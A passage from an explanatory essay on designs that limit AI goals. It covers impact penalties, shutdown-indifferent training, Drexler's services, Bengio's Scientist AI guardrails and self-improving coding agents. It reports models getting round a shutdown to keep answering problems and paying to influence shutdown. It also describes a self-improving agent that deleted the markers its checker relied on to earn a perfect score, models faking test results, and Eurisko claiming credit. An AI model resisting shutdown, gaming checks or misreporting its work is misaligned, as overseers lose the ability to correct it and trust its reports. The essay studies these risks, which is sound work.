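The number λ sets how strict the penalty is. The penalty covers gains in the agent's ability to achieve goals as well as losses. It applies to breaking a vase, which makes any goal that needs the vase harder to achieve, and to taking over a steel mill, which makes many goals easier to achieve.

Suppose ordering steel earns a reward of 1 and changes the agent's abilities by 0.02 on average, while seizing the mill earns 1.1 and changes them by 0.6. With λ = 1, ordering scores 0.98 and seizing scores 0.5. With λ = 0.1, ordering scores 0.998 and seizing scores 1.04, so the agent takes the mill. The agent's choice switches at a λ of about 0.17, which a designer wouldn't know in advance. Setting λ very high doesn't fully solve the problem, because the penalty treats good changes like bad ones and might stop the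 agent from doing anything useful.

Turner and colleagues first tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, the agent got past a box without pushing the box into a corner where it would be stuck. In another, it left its off switch alone. It did both even though the extra goals were random and contained no information about boxes or switches. In larger worlds built on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules, a single random goal was enough for the agent to do its job and avoid many side effects.

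Language models have since played in similar worlds. In Island Navigation, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into the water. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that four models with no special training for the game had average scores of 43.7 to 46.0, against a maximum of roughly 45. But the reward in that world already matches what the designers want, so a high score doesn't show that a model would avoid damage nobody had thought to penalise.

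The penalty has a loophole for agents that build other agents. It measures only what the agent itself can do, so an agent could build a powerful helper while keeping its own abilities the same. The helper could then take over the mill without lowering the agent's score. Armstrong has described this problem too. A designer could count the helper's abilities as the agent's own, but that requires a reliable way to tell a helper from any other machine.

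### Aiming for a range

Quantilizers and impact penalties both restrain an agent that still has a utility function. Since 2024, the mathematician Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have been developing agents that have no utility function to maximise. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* questions the assumption that some objective function would make an advanced AI behave morally. Instead of an objective function, the agent gets an aspiration, a range that the expected result should fall within.

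To stay in the range, the agent calculates the lowest and highest results it could expect to achieve from its current position, and records where its target falls between them. After each chance event, it recalculates these two limits and moves the target to the same relative position between them.

For example, an agent might run a workshop that should make 90 paperclips on average. It is waiting for steel, and a full delivery and a half delivery are equally likely. With a full delivery it could make anything from 0 to 200 clips, and with a half delivery from 0 to 100. Before the delivery, the average it can expect therefore ranges from 0 to 150, and 90 is 60% of the way up. If the full delivery arrives, the agent aims for 60% of 200, which is 120. If the half delivery arrives, it aims for 60% of 100, which is 60. The average of 120 and 60 is the required 90. If the target is a range, such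 as 85 to 95, the agent does the same calculation for both ends.

This agent meets its target as long as its expected result is in the range, so unlike Bostrom's paperclip AI, it has no reason to recount its paperclips endlessly. It also has less reason than a satisficer to hand its job to an ordinary maximiser, which would make far too many paperclips and miss the target. It could still build a maximiser whose goal was to get as close to 90 as possible, and that machine might recount for ever.

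A plan can have the right average and still be unsafe. The workshop would also average 90 if it gambled at even odds on making either 180 clips or none, or if it stole exactly enough steel for 90. Usually many plans will meet the target, and Heitzig prefers to choose among them by explicit safety criteria rather than at random. The criteria must then provide much of the safety that people once expected from the goal. The program itself also creates a risk, because to find the top of the scale it must calculate how an agent would get the highest possible result. If the agent can edit its own code, a small change could make it act on that calculation.

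Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes a milder change, in which the AI is still a maximiser. Developers would train it to value each extra unit of money or computing power less than the last, so that it would choose a guaranteed $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Suppose such an AI had a 50% chance of taking over the universe and a 50% chance of getting nothing. People would have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate if its utility rose in proportion to its share, but only more than a quarter if its utility rose with the square root of its share. A small offer would be enough only if extra resources lost their value to the AI much faster than that.

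### Agents that don't care how long they run

Discounting does not set a date for an agent to stop. A deadline does, but it gives the agent no reason to care what its machines do afterwards. With either limit, the agent may still resist if people try to switch it off early. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that, under six assumptions about an agent's preferences, the agent will try to prevent a shutdown if it prefers what it expects from staying on, and will try to cause one if it prefers what it expects from stopping.

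Thornley's solution is to train an agent that has no preference between runs of different lengths. It still prefers good runs to bad runs of the same length, but it chooses at random between short and long ones. Such an agent shouldn't be willing to give up anything to change when it stops.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward for this purpose. The agent plays the same small game many times, collecting coins before it shuts down, and it can press a button to delay the shutdown. Its reward for each run is:

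λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × coins collected ÷ most coins it could have collected in a run of that length

Here i is the number of the run, k is the number of lengths the agent can choose from, n is the number of earlier runs with the same length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and the agent chose the long one in each of the first four runs. On the fifth run, choosing long again multiplies its reward by 0.9² = 0.81, while choosing short multiplies it by 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23. The agent can't tell which run it is on, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best strategy is to choose a length at random each time and then collect as many coins as possible.

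The early tests used very simple agents. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) applied the reward to neural networks and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neural networks were trained with two standard algorithms. In games they hadn't seen before, both groups collected about 74% of the coins available for the length they had chosen, which was 11% and 18% better than networks with an ordinary reward. They scored 0.75 and 0.77 on a scale where 1 means a perfectly even choice between lengths.

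The language models also faced a harder test, in which they could pay to make an early shutdown less likely. For example, a model might have an even chance of a short run worth 10 or a long run worth 30, which averages 20. By interfering, it could get a 10% chance of a short run worth 9 and a 90% chance of a long run worth 28, which averages 26.1. A maximiser would interfere. A model that didn't care about length would not, because interfering gives a worse score for either length. *Towards shutdownable agents* gives these results:

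| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long run | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

A model that picks its answers according to these probabilities would still accept a lower score to influence the shutdown in 23% to 30% of cases, even though the last row looks like complete success. Llama also generalized too broadly and became reluctant to influence the shutdown even when doing so would have given a better score for either length. In an earlier experiment, the training reduced how often a smaller Llama model influenced a human overseer to gain more time, from 91% to 47%.

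Thorstad objects that the design gives up too much performance. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields 100, an ordinary agent presses the delay button and collects 100, while a neutral one averages 50.5. The loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. With only two lengths, though, the neutral agent always averages at least half the best result. Cullen and colleagues accept that total coins would be a more natural measure of usefulness, but an agent trained to maximise it would prefer longer runs and might resist shutdown.

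Indifference to length offers no guarantee about successors, a limit conceded in a reply to a question about the design. The agent would build other agents if doing so seemed like a good move for every possible length. According to the same reply, exact copies would also be neutral, and making capable successors without this trait would probably require new training. The agent would then have trouble giving them the goals it wanted, as Salib also argues. It also wouldn't give up anything to hide its attempts, so people would probably notice them. This is reassuring about an agent that copies itself, but a self-improving AI makes successors that differ from it, and the new training it needs for other reasons could remove the trait by accident.

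### When an imperfect agent rewrites itself

Omohundro expected self-improving agents to preserve their goals, and researchers have proved that a perfect maximiser loses nothing by being able to modify itself. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines an agent that is only nearly perfect. The agent can gain up to 1 unit of utility per step and discounts the future by a factor γ, so a unit received n steps from now counts as γ^n today. Its initial choices may lose it up to ε of the total expected utility.

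A small ε leaves room for very bad changes later on. Suppose the agent adopts a modification that will take effect at step t and lose it an amount L from then on. Today that loss counts for only γ^(t−1) × L, so if this is less than ε, a nearly perfect agent may accept it. The most the agent can lose, as measured at step t, is therefore:

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The second term is everything the agent could still have gained. With ε = 0.01, this is how long it takes before the guarantee is worthless:

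| Discount factor | Most utility the agent could gain | Step at which it may lose all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 918 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9 |

Here, an agent's behaviour can deteriorate much sooner if it discounts the future more heavily, which is a drawback of using discounting to try to make it less ambitious. Mistaken beliefs or a slightly wrong utility function don't cause this deterioration in an agent that otherwise optimises perfectly. If its utility function is wrong by 0.01 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, it can lose at most 0.2 out of a possible 10, however many times it modifies itself.

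These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate like this. They assume that the agent can change anything about itself at any time, that nobody corrects it, and that its utility function doesn't penalise self-modification. A careful designer could avoid all three conditions. But their definition covers any agent whose choices fall short of the best by up to ε, whether by mistake or on purpose. A satisficer that stops just below the best result could therefore make the same harmful changes to itself as a maximiser that makes small mistakes.

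### Whether language models keep to limits

Language models don't always keep following an instruction to hold a quantity steady. The 2025 BioBlue study gave models quantities to keep near a target. Models often managed this at first, then drifted towards maximising a quantity, even though the instructions set a bounded goal throughout.

Newer models also break explicit constraints. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models on economic tasks, and all of them sometimes broke constraints. The rate was 8.5% for GLM-5, 10.7% for GPT-5.4 and 40.6% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with most of the others between 24.2% and 28.8%. The tests put the models under various kinds of pressure, so the rates in ordinary work may be lower, but an agent that makes thousands of decisions would need a rate far below 8.5%.

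Another problem for designs that rely on random choice is that leading models are bad at sampling even from simple probability distributions, according to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026). When asked to write a multiple-choice question, for example, they strongly favour C as the right answer. A language model told to act as a quantilizer might therefore keep choosing the same few actions. A designer could supply random numbers from outside, since the models could correctly convert such numbers from one distribution to another. Training may also help, since Qwen and Llama learned to divide their probability almost evenly between short and long runs.

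Models have also ignored a shutdown to finish a limited task. In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad reviews, thirteen models were working through a list of maths problems when they learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown and answered more problems in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

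Thorstad doubts that these results reveal much about how models would behave in a catastrophe. The experiment covered a single task with no significant harm at stake, and most of the resistance came from Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind also found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to let the shutdown happen. Writing clear instructions takes much less work than retraining a model to be indifferent to how long it runs, but they work only as long as the model follows them.

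## Services and predictors without a lasting goal of their own

Quantilizers, impact penalties and shutdown training all restrain an agent that someone has already decided to build. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler questioned whether anyone needs such an agent. He argued that a large collection of AI services could do everything people want from a superintelligence. A service is a task that a program performs for a client, such as translating a document or designing a wing. It uses limited resources and ends after a limited time.

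### Broad knowledge for a small job

A translation system turns one text into another and then stops. It would translate better if it knew a lot about psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, and Drexler thinks it could have superhuman knowledge of them all without starting to scheme. If its developers train it for both quality and efficiency, it will use all its computing time on the text, because acquiring extra servers or resisting shutdown would slow it down.

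Drexler supports this with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which allows even a very intelligent system to have the goal of translating one page. In Drexler's view, instrumental goals such as self-preservation mostly serve final goals that have no limit in scope or time, so they are of little use to a system whose job ends in a minute. Unlike Bostrom's paperclip AI, a service has both a limit on effort and an end point.

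The cap works only if training produces the goal that the developers intended. Drexler points out that rewards shape a system during training and play no part once it is in use. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), agrees that the rewards stop, but adds that the system keeps behaving as if they were still coming. A service trained this way could therefore pursue something other than its assigned task.

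### How improvement can recur without a self-improver

AI research consists of human tasks, such as writing code, designing chips and running tests, none of which requires a system that can do everything. Drexler reasons that if AI can gradually automate human tasks in general, it can gradually automate these tasks too.

Suppose each new AI tool takes 50 days of coding, 30 days of testing and 20 days for people to decide what to build and whether to accept it. Each tool speeds up the development of later ones.

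| Round | Coding | Testing | Human decisions | Total days | What the round produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | A coding service that is five times as fast |
| 2 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 60 | A testing service that is six times as fast |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 35 | A coding service that is five times as fast again |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 27 | |

The improvement is recursive, but no program improves itself to serve a goal of its own. In round 3, people order a faster coding service, and the existing one writes it. The new version is fixed software that people can test before using. Brown's 1998 tool, which could write other programs but not rewrite itself while running, would have worked in much the same way.

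Drexler also thinks this is the easier way to make progress. A self-driving car maker can collect data from millions of miles of driving a day, train one new version centrally and send it to every car. No single car could learn as much from its own trips. Putting the whole research process into one agent would be harder, and Drexler sees no performance gain to make up for it.

By round 4, people's decisions take up 20 of the 27 days, so a company in a race would be tempted to skip them. Drexler replies that basic research, such as finding better algorithms, can run quickly and safely with little guidance, while people focus on guiding the products that act in the world. His claim seems too confident, because products can inherit faults from the tools that made them, as later versions of Hyperagents did.

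The process as a whole is still open-ended, since there is always a better tool to make, but no single system has endless improvement as its goal. The people and companies that order the work have that goal. Drexler thinks it would be natural for organisations to pursue power and resources, just as Bostrom expects agents to.

### Scientist AI

Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, would remove goals from the system that does the thinking. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that current training gives AI systems goals that nobody chose. Models first learn to imitate the writing of people who had goals. They then learn to get rewards, and sometimes the easiest way to get a reward is to deceive whoever gives it.

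The proposed alternative, Scientist AI, has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Scientist AI would be able to explain and predict the behaviour of agents, including deceptive ones, without being an agent itself.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs three things to become a dangerous agent: intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. Scientist AI is meant to have as much intelligence as possible, no goals, and no way to act except by giving probabilities. Having a goal here means preferring one outcome to another, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts photographs as accurately as it can has no such preference, but it would have one if its makers gave mistakes about one kind of photograph twice the weight of other mistakes.

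The system gives more weight to theories that are simple and that fit the data, and its answers are averages over all of them. Suppose an AI agent wants to add a chemical to a town's water supply. Two theories fit the evidence equally well, but one takes two fewer bits to write down. Since each extra bit halves a theory's weight, the shorter theory gets 80% of the weight and the longer one 20%. The shorter theory puts the chance of serious harm at 1% and the longer one puts it at 50%, so the system's estimate is:

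0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.108

If the limit is 5%, the system will block the plan. An ordinary neural network might have settled on the shorter theory, reported a 1% risk and let the plan go ahead.

This kind of check is called a guardrail. It blocks any action proposed by another AI if the estimated chance of harm is too high. Bengio and colleagues say that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find ways around it.

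The system also has to separate what people say from what is true. It records most of its training text in the form "someone wrote X", then estimates how likely X is to be true, treating its truth as one possible reason why they wrote it. If thousands of people write that the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they are mistaken. Only things like measurements, mathematical proofs and program outputs go into the data as facts.

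Like agents that seek information gain, Scientist AI aims to understand the world, but it doesn't act to achieve that aim. Given the coin that might be weighted, it could calculate that the first toss should yield 0.147 bits of information and advise a scientist to toss it. It would have no reason to toss the coin itself, build a faster tossing machine or stop someone from taking the coin away. Musk hopes that an AI's wish to understand the universe will lead it to protect people, but Bengio would rather have an AI that understands the universe without wanting anything.

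### What the safety proof covers

Training might give an AI goals that its developers didn't plan. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to show in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that this is unlikely if training satisfies a condition they call consequence invariance. Under this condition, the predictor learns to explain a fixed set of data, and nothing that happens as a result of its answers affects its training. This means developers can't choose between two versions by checking which one predicted better after release.

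This also applies to successors. Developers can add observations made after release to a later predictor's data, but they mustn't select that predictor for the effects of its answers. An organisation could find this rule hard to follow for long, since its customers and funders will prefer whichever version has served them well.

The main result puts a limit on the chance of training a dangerous predictor:

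chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, when possible predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective. Training can multiply this share by at most C. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C is instead a billion, the limit is 1, which rules out nothing.

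Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because they consider only harms that require many coordinated errors. Suppose a plot succeeds only if the guardrail wrongly approves 20 actions. If it has an independent 10% chance of approving each one, the chance of approving all 20 is 1 in 10²⁰. But the errors wouldn't be independent if the predictor had a hidden goal that the plot served. Bengio and colleagues answer that predictors with such a goal are also rare, and that training gives no signal that would lead to them.

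That is a plausible argument that C is small, but it does not measure C. They also acknowledge that an optimiser hidden in the network might give sensible explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They set out what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but do not give a finished method for it.

The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build around the predictor. It also measures safety against the best conclusions the system could draw from its data. If the data contain no sign that a chemical is poisonous, a perfectly honest predictor may approve it.

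### LawZero's progress and Bengio's change of mind

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. According to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026), the money will help pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada. The funding is far less than the billions Bengio thinks a full-scale model would cost.

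LawZero's main result so far is the proof. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the proof as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions. The group plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It also plans to retrain existing models, which would be quicker but would lose the mathematical guarantee. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero aims to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI.

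LawZero has also reported an experiment in which researchers disturbed an existing language model's internal signals while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. All the models tested could do this easily, often with perfect accuracy. After seeing examples, they could also tell two kinds of disturbance apart, one of which developers have used in training. A model might therefore be able to detect when it is being trained and behave differently. The experiment supports Bengio's worry about current AI but doesn't test his alternative.

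For years, Bengio played down colleagues' warnings. In an open letter in the publication Transformer, Bengio (2026) recalls telling himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a solution in time, which he now calls motivated reasoning. ChatGPT convinced him that AI was much further along than he had assumed, and he changed the direction of his research in 2023.

His view changed again as he worked on the proof. In April 2026, he told Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast that about eight months of mathematics had made him more optimistic about preventing accidental loss of control. He had come to think that a small group using AI to seize power was probably the more likely disaster. In the October letter, he wrote that he had "never been more confident" of being on a path to AI that remains under human control, but he also called for AI development to slow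 down and urged people who put safety first to leave the leading companies. His confidence was in his own approach and didn't extend to that of the companies, which alarmed him. But he became confident before anyone had shown that a working Scientist AI behaves as the theory predicts.

### Limiting what an AI can do

Bounded AI, a 2025 proposal, lets an AI act but restricts its range of abilities. The AI would be very good at what its job requires and too weak at everything else to cause a catastrophe. An AI that designs drugs, for example, doesn't need to know about politics or persuasion. A bounded AI's effects should stay within its field, and people should be able to interrupt it before any damage becomes serious. The model example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and can't do much else. A more fanciful example is a scientific AI that knows only Sumerian, so it would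 struggle to get anything done if it escaped.

The proposal is not meant for every job. When the same skills can do both good and harm, weakening the AI in other areas doesn't help. The proposal therefore excludes automating AI safety research as a whole, but allows automating small parts that people can check. It relied on evidence from early 2025, when a leading model could answer PhD-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly. General models have since become strong in many more fields, so developers would have to create such gaps deliberately.

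A reader objected that other groups would still build unlimited AI. The reply was that people's willingness to take that risk depends partly on the alternatives, so a useful bounded system might make them less willing. That would help with companies that mainly want a useful product, but not with a group that wants the most powerful AI possible.

In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division, said that the company would work towards "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that serve people and mostly specialise in particular problems, such as medical diagnosis and clean energy. He contrasted this with an unlimited system that acts with a high degree of autonomy. His plan would limit an AI's breadth and independence, but not how far it could surpass people within its field. Limiting an AI to one field may not be enough to make it safe, because an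 AI that knew more about disease than any doctor might also know how to make a disease worse.

### Whether people would settle for a tool

The usual objection to all these plans is that agents are more useful, so someone will build them. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which recommends a route and leaves the driving to the user. Critics answered that a system that can act on its own is better at almost any job. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that such a system would also become more intelligent, because it could choose what to calculate, what to study and which experiments to run.

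Drexler replies that services can include agents for particular tasks, so an unlimited agent would add nothing. He also thinks competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to an AI, because they can take its advice quickly and still decide for themselves. Companies have nevertheless concentrated on building general agents, and Bengio conceded to Wiblin that the world is demanding them.

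Bengio now wants to build an agent out of the predictor. A surrounding program would suggest actions and use the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal and to cause harm. Suppose a company wants cheaper steel. Asking for a discount has a 60% chance of working and almost no risk of serious harm. Changing supplier has an 80% chance of working and a 0.5% risk, and hacking the supplier's price list has a 95% chance and a 40% risk. If the limit on risk is 1%, the program would change supplier.

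The 2025 paper warned about a very similar arrangement, in which someone repeatedly asks the predictor what an agent would do, carries out its answers and reports back what happened. Bengio's version adds a safety limit, but the surrounding program could search for the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor wrongly passes one harmful action in 100,000, a program that considers a million highly effective but harmful actions will find about ten that seem safe. Bengio believes he can extend the guarantees to such an agent, but the 2026 proof doesn't.

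Wiblin also summarizes critics' objection that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because the leading companies are moving so quickly. Bengio doesn't guarantee that it will be ready in time. He says that even a 1% chance of everyone dying justifies trying several approaches, and that he doesn't see a better one.

### Answers that change what they predict

A predictor that cannot act directly can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. Suppose it has to publish the chance that a bank will fail this month. If it publishes 5%, customers stay calm and the real chance is 5%. If it publishes 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the real chance is 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but a predictor that chose forecasts to be right as often as possible would publish 99%, because the more likely outcome would then happen 99% of the time instead of 95%.

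Bengio and colleagues don't let results after release affect a predictor's training, because a predictor trained only on fixed past data gets no reward for making the world easier to predict. In 2025, they suggested that the predictor could also answer as if it didn't exist or couldn't influence events. That removes the incentive to influence events through its answers, but an answer may be wrong once people have heard it.

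Their 2026 design has the predictor estimate what would happen after each possible announcement. A separate program then chooses among the announcements that would turn out to be accurate, using rules that people can inspect. For the bank, a sensible rule would choose 5%. The program can also withhold an answer that seems too dangerous. This is a good way to keep the choice out of the predictor, but whoever writes the rules still decides whether the bank survives.

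### Many services acting as one agent

Bounded services can also combine into a system that pursues an open-ended goal. Suppose a company asks a planning service every Monday how to raise its profits. It passes the plan to services that handle purchasing, advertising and AI development, then saves the results in a file for the next Monday. Each service stops when it finishes its job, but the system continues to pursue profit because of the file and the weekly request. By Armstrong's behavioural test, the system as a whole has profit as a goal, and it improves its own parts to make more.

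Drexler argues that a group of agents needn't behave like one agent with one utility function, even if each member is perfectly rational. Developers can also have some services criticise or attack the work of others, and he expects collusion among them to be fragile. But he accepts that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in a system of services need more study.

Bengio reports that in 2026 AI agents coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified, including cyberattacks, and he considers cooperation a natural result whenever agents have overlapping goals. Services built from the same model are likely to have overlapping goals and to miss the same faults, so they would be poor checks on one another. If copies of Scientist AI really have no goals, they avoid the problem of overlapping goals, but they would still miss the same faults. The 2025 plan includes using one copy to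 check another, but the 2026 proof covers only a single predictor, not several interacting.

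## What self-improving programs have been asked to do, from Eurisko to 2026

Drexler's network of services and Bengio's predictor are still mostly plans, but programs that rewrite parts of themselves have existed since about 1980. Their makers have usually given them a narrow measure of success and let them search widely for ways to score higher on it. Two of the best-known programs also found ways to raise their scores without doing the intended task.

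### Eurisko

The AI researcher Douglas Lenat built Eurisko to look for interesting ideas. His earlier program, AM, had done this in mathematics with rules of thumb he supplied. Eurisko could also invent new rules and revise old ones. The program itself gave every idea and rule a number for its worth, and spent most of its time on those with high numbers. Its goal was open-ended because nobody specified what it should find.

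One of the rules that Eurisko invented soon had almost the highest possible worth. Lenat explained in 1983 that whenever the program made a valuable discovery, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. He found this kind of problem hard to prevent because the rules could reach all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually set aside a small part of the program that the rest couldn't change.

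Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, writes that AM and Eurisko came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted, but that both stopped making progress. So many programs had stalled that some researchers called the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". Programs stall partly because each discovery gives them more ideas to combine, and so more combinations to search. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, but 100 can form 4,950.

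Hall didn't think this ruled out unlimited improvement. By the same reasoning, evolution should have stopped at single-celled life. Science as a whole doesn't seem to have a limit either, although every scientist does. The best-known recent program borrows from both evolution and science.

### Testing changes instead of proving them

Schmidhuber, who designed the curious agents that seek compression progress, also proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will raise its expected utility. For most real changes, nobody can produce such a proof. For example, an extra testing tool may help one language model but hinder another.

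Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with an experiment. Their system begins with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that gives the model instructions and tools. The model stays the same throughout, and the agent rewrites the program around it. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
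2. The parent studies the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

The system favours parents with high scores and few children. In a simplified version of the rule, an agent's weight is its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that scores 40% and has eight children gets a weight of 40/9 ≈ 4.4, while one that scores 20% and has one child gets 20/2 = 10, so the system is more than twice as likely to pick the lower-scoring agent. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of becoming a parent.

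Keeping an archive of earlier agents matters because a useful change may lower the score at first. In one run, the new agents at rounds 4 and 56 did worse than their parents, but the system kept building on them and eventually produced an agent that beat all the earlier ones. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each change had to build on the latest working version, one bad change made later improvements harder. When they had the original agent write every change, progress soon tapered off.

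The system ran for 80 rounds on each of two sets of programming tasks. SWE-bench tasks require changes to existing Python software, often in several files. Polyglot tasks are shorter and cover several programming languages. The table gives the share of tasks solved, including in tests of the best agent with a different model or a different set of tasks.

| Test | Original agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
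| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, after switching to the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, after switching to the model o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, with the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The agents had learned to view and edit part of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts and pick the best. These techniques help with most programming, which explains why the gains carried over, though some shrank considerably.

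In the paper's subtitle, "open-ended" describes the search, which doesn't aim at a particular final design and keeps variants that may prove useful much later. The goal is bounded in three of the ways that could limit the cave robot: the score can't exceed 100%, only the chosen programming tasks count, and the run ends after 80 rounds. The agents also don't need a goal of improving forever, because a surrounding program, which they can't edit, prompts each new change.

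### A perfect score for removing the evidence

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to correct a fault in its language model so that its agents wouldn't invent test results. When the model had a lot of text to process, it sometimes wrote that it had run a test and the software had passed, although it had run nothing.

To measure this, the system inserted markers into the record whenever the agent actually used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own writing, it was imitating a tool rather than using one. Each agent attempted three tasks, and its scores were averaged. The maximum average was 2 points, for using tools throughout and inventing nothing.

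In 150 rounds, one line of agents legitimately reached a score of 1.67, for example by removing invented results from the model's text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes. It had removed the markers that the checking program relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the program found nothing wrong even though the model could still invent results.

As with Eurisko's credit-claiming rule, the cheat worked because the program could alter something used to evaluate it. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking program from the agents, and found that cheating was more common when it was visible, but the agents could still edit the record that it read. The system also favors high-scoring agents as parents, so other things being equal it was more likely to build on the agent that cheated than on the one that had made real progress.

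### The successors of 2026

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, an October 2026 paper, compares the scores of several such systems. The Mendel Gödel Machine has the highest scores. Liu, Liu and colleagues (*Mendel Gödel Machine*, 2026) designed it to learn more from each failure. In the original system, an agent usually studied one failed attempt at a time. In the new one, it can compare its attempts at several tasks, or its own attempt with that of an agent from another branch of the family tree. If an agent fails at two unrelated tasks and never ran its own code in either, that habit is a more likely cause than anything specific to one of the tasks.

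With 24 self-modifications, the system raised its score on 60 SWE-bench tasks from 68.3% to 78.3%, and on Polyglot from 50.8% to about 93%. Without the comparisons between branches, it reached only 74.6% on Polyglot. The Polyglot result is impressive, but the SWE-bench gain amounts to six more tasks, and the high cost of each run limited how often Liu and colleagues could repeat the experiment. The scores also aren't directly comparable with those of 2025, because the new system uses a newer language model and its first agent already did better on SWE-bench than the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent.

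The Darwin Gödel Machine has a fixed procedure for deciding what an agent should improve next. Hyperagents, the program whose later versions inherited an instruction to skip certificate checks, can rewrite that procedure too (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried it on jobs other than programming, including predicting whether conferences had accepted papers about AI and designing rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot.

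The program built itself a memory and a way of tracking its results. It noted that one version had begun to accept 94% of the papers, after an earlier version had been too harsh. Its accuracy at predicting the conferences' decisions rose from 0% to 71%, though it started at zero partly because it didn't yet give answers in the right format. This score measures agreement with past reviewers, who may have been wrong about a paper.

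Zhang and colleagues then moved the improved program to a new task, grading solutions to very hard mathematics problems. They held its improvement procedure fixed and ran it for 50 rounds to produce better graders. The best graders typically reached 63% accuracy, while those produced by the original procedure typically scored zero. Moving only the improvement procedure worked almost as well. This is good evidence that the program had learned something general about improving programs.

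As the paper acknowledges, this isn't evidence that improvement speeds up without limit. When both versions could keep revising their procedures for 200 rounds, the one with the head start reached 64% and the one without it reached 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the main experiments, people also kept control of the tests and the rule for choosing parents.

### Control and creativity

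Jeff Clune, who worked on both the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, had written about the dangers of such systems several years earlier. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argued that open-ended search is hard to control for the same reason that it is creative. They separated three things that can differ:

- what the designers hope to get, which normally includes safety;
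- what the search rewards;
- what the resulting agents come to want.

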